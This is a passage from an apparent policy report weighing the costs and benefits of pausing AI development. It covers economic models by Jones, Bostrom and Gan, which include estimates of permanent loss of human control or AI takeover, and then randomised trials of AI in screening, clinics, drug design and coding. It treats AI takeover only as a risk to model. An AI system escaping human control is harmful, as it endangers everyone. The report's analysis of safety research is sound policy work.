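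The acceptable risk under this rule also differs between rich and poor people. With risk aversion of 2, the average American should refuse a yearly risk above about 1.7 percent. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and should accept up to 4 percent. A pause that suits Americans may therefore be worse for people in poorer countries who would rather accept the risk.

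### Why longer lives change Jones's answer

The only benefit in Jones's first model is consumption. In his second, AI also reduces deaths from other causes. The extinction risk now comes all at once, when people adopt the AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking.

In one model, the economy without AI grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth to 10 percent. If faster growth is the only benefit and risk aversion is 2, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. Immediate, unlimited wealth would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years, the limit rises to 29 percent.

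Extra years of life have this effect because they do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Someone who cared only about expected years would accept up to a 50 percent risk to live 200 years instead of 100. Jones discounts later years by 1 percent a year, which lowers the figure. Adding this discount rate to the death rate gives 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it. A stream of life-years is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 without AI and 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 with it, so the gamble breaks even at a 25 percent risk. Faster growth accounts for the other 4 percentage points.

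Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical advances. Jones assumes that the death rate halves, without offering evidence of how likely this is. His calculations imply that someone who expects advanced AI mainly to make people richer should be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure cancer.

Without the medical gains, people who give more weight to the future are more cautious. In the case of unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With the medical gains, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever, and the model counts the well-being of everyone in it. When he instead fixes the number of births and ignores discounting, the acceptable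 risk is 50 percent.

Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since either gives each person a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk. He also acknowledges that the models leave out safety research, which could make AI less dangerous and so might make it best to wait.

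Other economists have modelled reasons to wait. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in 2024 to include safety progress during a pause and growth that does not come from AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that adopting a new technology later can be best if its harm is partly irreversible. The same reasoning favoured waiting in the case of the scan reader that hospitals could not stop using.

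In 2025, Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk. His first paper had valued an American life at about $10 million, which implies that removing a 1 percent chance of extinction would be worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is a quarter of the average American's consumption. A government that spent this much on safety might not need to give up any of the benefits of AI, if the money actually reduced the risk by that amount.

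### A gamble for people alive today

The strongest defence of haste is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom is a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction. In this paper he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

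He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, doctors could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

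**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and *x* must be below one third. The argument is the same as Jones's argument about longer lives, but with a much larger gain. The difference between 33 and 97 percent comes almost entirely from a conjecture about how much superintelligence could improve medicine.

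Most people would value their thirteenth century of life less than their next decade. Bostrom therefore also tries a version that discounts later years at a rate from health economics. In the simple choice between now and never, this lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 percent, so it hardly affects the conclusion.

Unequal access to the treatments affects the acceptable risk much more. Several readers who responded to Bostrom online doubted that everyone would get them. Suppose that only 1 percent of people do, and the rest live another 40 years as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and *x* must be below about 25 percent. This average is misleading, because the other 99 percent would risk their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom discusses at length how the gains from an early launch differ between young and old, or rich and poor,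 but he leaves aside the possibility that some countries or companies would keep most of them.

One critic pointed out an awkward consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the rule would approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people if the remaining 4 percent lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such decisions.

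### How long to wait for safety

A choice between now and never leaves out the option that most advocates of a slowdown want, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom's timing model includes it. It has four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the chance falls by 10 percent of its value each year, *r* is 0.105.
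- *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, 2.5 percent, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years.
- *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent.

Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the danger has fallen to a certain level and then launch:

**Risk at the best launch date = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the break-even point is a risk of about 19 percent. At that level, waiting another year would make the launch about 2 percentage points safer. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and roughly four fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries, so the loss is also about 2 points. After that, each further year of waiting loses more life than it saves.

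The table gives the best waiting times from this formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

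Both very fast and very slow safety research tend to favour an early launch. Fast research soon makes AI safe enough to launch, while slow research barely reduces the risk and people die during the wait. In the extreme case where research achieves nothing, the formula implies launching at once even if the risk is 95 percent.

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. If people value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the optimal delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant centuries lose most of their value while dying soon remains nearly as bad. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the optimal delay falls to 6.7 years. If life would improve enough, this discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner.

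He also doubts that safety research would advance at a steady rate. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects research to progress rapidly for some weeks or months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

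In one version, researchers also test the finished system repeatedly, and a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. People can then launch the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, which works better than a fixed date. This resembles the three-month trial of the scan reader, except that researchers must learn about the danger before release. The approach also requires a company to hold back a finished and very valuable product because of a bad test result. Bostrom acknowledges that testing does little good if decision-makers ignore the results.

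Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly is riskier than his advice to pause afterwards. It assumes that companies will recognise AGI when they have it, that the AGI will be safe enough to study, and that competitors will leave them time to study it. He observes that any leading company is currently only a few months ahead. If companies hurried and then could not pause, they would face the danger without the burst of safety research that was meant to reduce it.

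### People not yet born, and people nobody asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He finds this strange for a philosopher whose earlier work helped inspire longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. He also complains that if anyone objects to the conclusion, Bostrom can disown it by saying he was merely calculating what one moral view implies.

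Bostrom told critics online that the person-affecting view is not his considered position, though it might be part of it, and that working through one part at a time is useful when ethics is complicated. He also pointed out that voters and governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. But they do not ignore the future altogether. Governments plan for centuries when they store nuclear waste, and many people would be sorry if humanity ended even if they lost nothing by it themselves.

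A small concern for later generations makes a big difference to the timing. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for people alive today is 9.4 years away, when the risk is 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent. The sacrifice would be shared unequally, since about 39 percent of people alive today would die before the launch, compared with 21 percent under the shorter wait.

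Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom reduces what people want to how long and how well they live. Bostrom considers one exception, people's concern for their relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel. That exception does not cover someone who wants humanity to continue, or who dislikes the idea of living for a thousand years.

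Bostrom's paper does not address consent, which Haggstrom thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". In his view, nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Unlike a patient who can refuse risky surgery, people could not opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Requiring consent also has drawbacks, since people who die during a delay may not have agreed to wait. Still, failing to rescue someone from old age differs from exposing them to a new danger, and Bostrom's calculation does not account for this difference.

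### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom doubts that governments could carry out the pause his formula describes. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In Graham and Wiener's terms, most of these are countervailing risks, and they include the following:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, so people refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
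- Development continues in secret, or in countries that take less care.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into military programmes, where the public can see less of it.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once it ends.
- A government builds a system of control to enforce the pause and keeps it afterwards.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

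Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so he shows only that a pause might backfire. The dangers also vary with the kind of pause. If the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, no new regulator is needed, and the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may push work into the military. A strict worldwide ban would avoid that problem but would be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, although the present race leaves little room for it.

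He worries about a permanent ban partly because of how people make decisions. When launch day arrives, they may say "not today", and then say it again on every later date. Young and healthy people can wait for decades, and if they are always in charge, each generation may leave the launch to the next.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Recent proposals for pacing AI are meant to keep the danger low without letting a rival country take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a regulator can achieve both goals and what customers would lose.

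The model describes an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. It starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated them by judgment.

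The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet:

**Hazard rate = (danger of the current model + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × e^(−S)**

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69. A company that advances more slowly faces less of the second danger each month but is exposed to the first for more months.

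A risk ceiling limits this hazard rate. In Gan's example, the ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies combined. A deadline limits how late each advance may arrive. The limit in this example is 12 months, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to halve almost six times. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

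Gan also describes a plan that would work if safety research were at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year only on safety research, then builds stronger models on the original schedule, one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

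Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, even though they get no services for the first 30 months. The figure is low because Gan expects computing power and the quality of AI to rise so fast that the later years account for most of the value. Over the first two years alone, customers lose all of the value. A company or hospital that relied on AI in its daily work might not survive until the better services arrived.

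On the other hand, Gan does not discount the value of future services for the chance of a catastrophe. If he did, the delay would look much more worthwhile. At full speed, there is only a 25 percent chance that anyone is still in control to enjoy the later services, so customers could expect less than 30 percent of the services' full value. With the delay, they could expect about 80 percent.

Fewer services would be lost if regulators knew more about safety research. If they were sure it was as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this type that loses the fewest services would need only seven and a half months of pure safety work. It would forgo 4.1 percent of five-year services and again leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

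These results depend heavily on the 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan notes that other forecasters have estimated a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the ceiling were proportionally lower, the year-long plan would still give up 13 percent of services but would lower the risk by only about 9 percentage points, instead of 67.

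The model also leaves out the lives that AI might save, which are the main benefit in Bostrom's model. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If AI is delayed by a year, only the deaths it would have prevented in that year count against the delay, and nobody knows how many that would be.

### When slowing down adds danger

A slowdown can increase total risk even if every company obeys it. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) distinguish risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress, as does Gan. If a company takes twice as long to reach the same level of AI, it faces the same total risk from advancing and more risk from the models it runs in the meantime. The extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

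Gan tests a rule that limits research on stronger models and sets aside computing power for safety. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. By contrast, a 12-month pause at the start, while the models are still fairly harmless, lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the company later has more computing power and gets through the dangerous stage faster. This result assumes that going twice as fast is only twice as dangerous. If it is more than twice as dangerous, the rush after a pause could add risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out.

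A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers a case in which one country slows down while another, six months behind, keeps racing. In this case, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world as a whole. The ceiling slows the leader mostly late in development, when the other country can catch up by building very capable but less safe models. This is a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's sense, though the people who adopted the ceiling would also be in danger.

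If both countries pause, neither has to fear falling behind as long as each can catch the other cheating in time. Catching cheating in time gets harder as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can advance faster. In Gan's example, the countries would have reason to keep to a pause for about 19 months, or almost 32 months if checking on each other cost half as much. Better inspections might therefore help sustain a long pause more than a stricter treaty would.

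### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The table changes one assumption at a time to show where the disagreement comes from. It starts from the earlier case in which a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk and the risk falls by 10 percent a year. All rows but the last use Bostrom's formulas. The last row is based on the assumptions that people care only whether humanity survives, and that other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year until superintelligence removes that risk.

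| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less, by 3 percent a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 19.5 years | 6% |
| Risk falls by 1 percent a year instead of 10 | None | 50% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 38 years | 1% |

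Impatience and the quality of life change the best length of delay by a few years. Three other assumptions matter much more: how many years of life AI would add, whether future generations count, and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom agrees that counting future generations matters, and noted in 2003 that it could justify very long delays. He says that if anti-aging treatments arrived without superintelligence, people alive today could wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such treatments are.

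Only moral argument can settle the question about future generations, but the other two questions are partly factual. The speed of safety research may matter most for a pause in the near future, because it could lead the two sides to agree. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger by 64 percent. With that rate and a starting risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of 3.4 years, more than three times the delay that Gan's deadline allows. So if research is that productive and the danger that high, even someone who cares only about people alive today should want a substantial pause. But, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

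## Controlled trials of what AI adds in medicine and at work

Researchers have directly measured what patients and workers gain from some of today's AI tools. The best evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Any estimate of the benefits lost by delaying a tool depends on knowing what would happen without it, which researchers can learn from the people who don't get it.

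### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial that Newton cites against a slowdown is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Researchers at Lund University ran it within Sweden's national screening programme, with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

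*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. This is an increase of 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) of 9 to 51 percent. Radiologists called back almost the same number of healthy women in each group (772 with AI and 765 without), and the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings.

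These results are for radiologists working with software, which they often overruled. They called back only 39 percent of the women whom Transpara put in its highest risk band.

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was reported later. These cancers are found after a normal screening and before the next one, and they tend to be aggressive. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

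ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent. But the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) to 18 percent more, so the drop may be due to chance. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel calls the drop nonsignificant but still sees a future for AI in screening.

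The researchers designed MASAI to answer the more modest question of whether interval cancers would rise by 20 percent or more if radiologists did much less reading. They probably would not, since the upper end of the range is an 18 percent rise.

### Turning a trial result into a cost of delay

The basic sum is short:

**Cost of delay = effect per person × people reached per year × years of delay**

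Suppose a country screens a million women a year, and its government makes clinics wait a year before adopting the MASAI method, which all of them would otherwise adopt at once. The table shows the estimated losses from that delay, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the trial's counts.

| Outcome | Effect of AI per 1,000 women | What a one-year delay changes | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
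| Cancers found at screening | 1.4 more | 1,400 fewer | 500 to 2,300 fewer |
| Interval cancers | 0.2 fewer | 210 more | 280 fewer to 700 more |
| Healthy women called back | 0.1 more | 85 fewer | 1,500 fewer to 1,400 more |
| Readings by radiologists | 920 fewer | 920,000 more | Very narrow |

The most certain loss is radiologists' time. Whether patients lose anything as a result depends on what radiologists would have done with that time. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes Jessie Gommers suggesting that they could do other clinical work and so shorten waiting times.

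The number of people reached is easy to exaggerate. If only half the clinics would have bought the software that year, every figure in the table halves. A three-year delay triples the figures only if the clinics would have adopted the software at the start and nothing better would have become available.

The confidence intervals also don't account for the possibility that the method works less well elsewhere. Hernström and colleagues mention two other studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which AI raised detection by only 4 to 5 percent. At that rate the delay would mean 200 to 250 fewer cancers detected instead of 1,400, well below the bottom of MASAI's range. They suspect the gap comes from differences in the software and in how it was fitted into the radiologists' work. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so American clinics could not expect to save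 nearly half their readings.

A slowdown harms only the people AI would have kept out of Newton's "baseline" of 795,000 Americans in the meantime, and trials like MASAI are needed to find out how many that is.

### Why a cancer found earlier is not yet a life saved

The published MASAI results do not compare deaths, so they do not show whether finding a cancer earlier saves lives. A cancer missed this year may be found at the woman's next screening, one and a half to two years later, and she may do just as well. Or the cancer may be one that would never have troubled her, and finding it, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless surgery.

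The trial's counts give some reason to interpret its results cautiously. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer at the start. Some of the other 65 cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, some might never have caused symptoms, and chance may explain a few. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. But every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, including any that were harmless.

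The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections helped patients. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly. But radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind, compared with 6 in the control group. They also found more cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. Earlier treatment very likely helped at least some of these women.

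Estimating how many deaths a year's delay would cause also requires the share of these women whom earlier diagnosis would save. Using invented shares, the delay would cause about 70 deaths if one in 20 would be saved, or between 25 and 115 given the uncertainty about detection, and about 7 if one in 200 would be. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of later screening rounds are still needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

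### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Two studies from Nairobi show how much findings can depend on which outcome is measured. Penda Health runs primary care clinics there, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Its AI Consult tool sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red light. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

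In the first study, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones had involved AI. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Using the same kind of multiplication as above, Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

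When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got answers from fewer than 40 percent of patients. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. When two of those doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

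Four days after that study ended, a more independent one began. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

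Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the AI group did slightly better, with about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more). For Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, a one-year delay would therefore mean around 2,000 extra treatment failures, far below the figure of 51,000 errors, though the result could range from 5,200 extra failures to 400 fewer.

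The studies need not contradict each other. In the second trial, independent doctors rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool than without it. But about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure with or without AI, so there was little room for improvement, and the trial was only large enough to detect a drop in failures of roughly half or more. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already audits its clinicians closely, and that the tool might help more where care is worse.

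Clinicians' habits mattered too. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent, but the officers fully followed it in fewer than 20 percent. In the earlier study they had also ignored many alerts at first, until Penda's managers began coaching them and telling them how they ranked against colleagues. A clinic that buys such a tool without providing this coaching and feedback may gain little from it, in which case a regulatory delay would do the clinic little harm.

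### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company Insilico Medicine used its AI software to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, which Insilico ran with outside collaborators.

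The trial divided 71 patients at 22 sites in China equally between a placebo and three doses of the drug. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main purpose was to check safety over 12 weeks, but the lung function result drew attention. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (2025). The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reported that liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

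This is promising for a disease with few treatments, but only about 18 patients received each dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The best of three doses also tends to look better than it is, because its ranking is partly due to luck.

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Other candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 and one in phase 2a.

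The tracker also gives the FDA's rough averages for all drugs. About a third of those in phase 2 go on to phase 3, and 25 to 30 percent of those get through phase 3. A drug entering phase 2 therefore has an 8 to 10 percent chance of reaching the FDA's final review. The expected harm from delaying such a drug is the harm if it works, multiplied by that chance. If a working drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay means 80 to 100 more deaths on average, though in most cases it means none. Rentosertib's good early result should raise its odds, but nobody can say by how much.

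AI is also supposed to speed up drug design. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth testing, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. If that is right, a ban on AI in drug design might delay such a molecule by one and a half to three years, assuming that chemists would have found it without AI. The 13-month figure is the company's own and covers only the stage before human trials.

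### Programmers and their assistants

Gains at work are easier to count because a trial can measure output within weeks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The firms gave randomly selected programmers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 programmers, those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced programmers gained more. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, and the number of completed tasks is weak evidence of code quality.

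A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found instead that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but it made them 19 percent slower, with the estimate ranging from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

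A delay that kept those programmers from using AI in early 2025 would have saved them time. Their mistake about their own speed is also a reason to be cautious about testimonials, including those in Korom and colleagues' survey, where every clinician who had used AI Consult and responded said that it improved the care they gave.

METR's first result is already out of date. METR started another experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 percent less time. Both differences could be due to chance.

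METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work where AI helps most. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to go without it for a trial.

The calculation of benefits lost to delay assumes that AI's effect per person stays fixed. But for the programmers in both of METR's experiments, the best estimate of that effect went from a slowdown to a speedup in about a year. A company that used the 2025 figure to decide on a three-year ban would badly underestimate the benefits it was giving up.

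### Which precautions would have blocked these tools

A slowdown of frontier models would not have prevented most of these benefits. Transpara is specialised image-reading software that both American and European regulators have cleared for sale, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so no approval rule delayed it.

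| Tool | Ban on one use | Approval before release | Slowdown of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | A ban on AI in cancer screening would block it. | It has passed. A rule that demanded proof of fewer deaths would have stopped it. | No effect |
| AI Consult | A ban on AI advice to clinicians would block it. | A rule covering such tools could have delayed it. | A halt before GPT-4o came out in 2024 would have blocked this version. A halt now would not. |
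| Rentosertib | A ban on AI in drug design would have blocked or delayed it. | Medicines law already keeps it off the market until it passes further trials. | Probably none, since Insilico used its own specialised software. |
| Coding assistants | An employer's ban would block them. | A rule covering general-purpose models could have delayed them. | An earlier halt would have blocked the versions that helped most. |

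Approval rules can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence the rules require. The Swedish researchers had to use Transpara on 53,000 women to learn what it does for patients. Strong precaution would have forbidden the trial, which is the problem Wildavsky raised. Drug regulators avoid this problem by allowing trials before approval and enlarging them in stages, and an approval rule for AI could do the same.

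### What the trials cannot show

None of these trials shows what happens when everyone has the tool. Most of the 16 radiologists in MASAI were very experienced, and all the images came from one make of machine. If a whole country adopts the method, some clinics will use it carelessly, while others may be so short of radiologists that the saved time is worth far more than it was in Sweden. Similarly, a company whose programmers finish 26 percent more tasks does not necessarily earn 26 percent more, since other parts of the business may not keep up.

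Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they could attribute to AI Consult, but they acknowledge that their trial could not rule out rare harms. If a harm occurs in none of about 4,700 patients, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600. At that rate, about 250 people would be harmed in 400,000 visits a year.

Slow harms are even harder to detect, because follow-up lasted only 14 days in Kenya and 12 weeks for rentosertib. One such harm is that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 percent before its introduction to 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised,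 so something else may have changed as well. Clinicians may also gain skills from using AI. Over the eleven weeks of the first Penda study, those with AI Consult became less likely to trigger a red alert in the first place, though they may only have become better at writing notes that the software accepts.

Trials also take so long that the AI they test is out of date by the time the results are published. Agweyu and colleagues published their results in June 2026 on a model that OpenAI had first released two years earlier, and they describe the results as a benchmark for that time. A newer model might help Penda's patients more.

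Nobody can run a trial of a drug that only a future model could find. Rentosertib shows that AI can help produce a plausible candidate, but one drug isn't enough to estimate how many more a stronger model would produce, or how many would work. Each year of a slowdown also wouldn't necessarily delay those cures by a year. Phase 3 alone takes one to four years, and if hospitals and patients for trials are already scarce, some of the new candidates would have had to wait anyway.

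## Safety records of AI in use on roads and in software defence

Driverless taxis and AI tools that find security flaws are now used widely enough for researchers to study their records, which can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial. In both fields, holding AI back may itself be dangerous, because human drivers kill people and criminals break into software with unrepaired flaws.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

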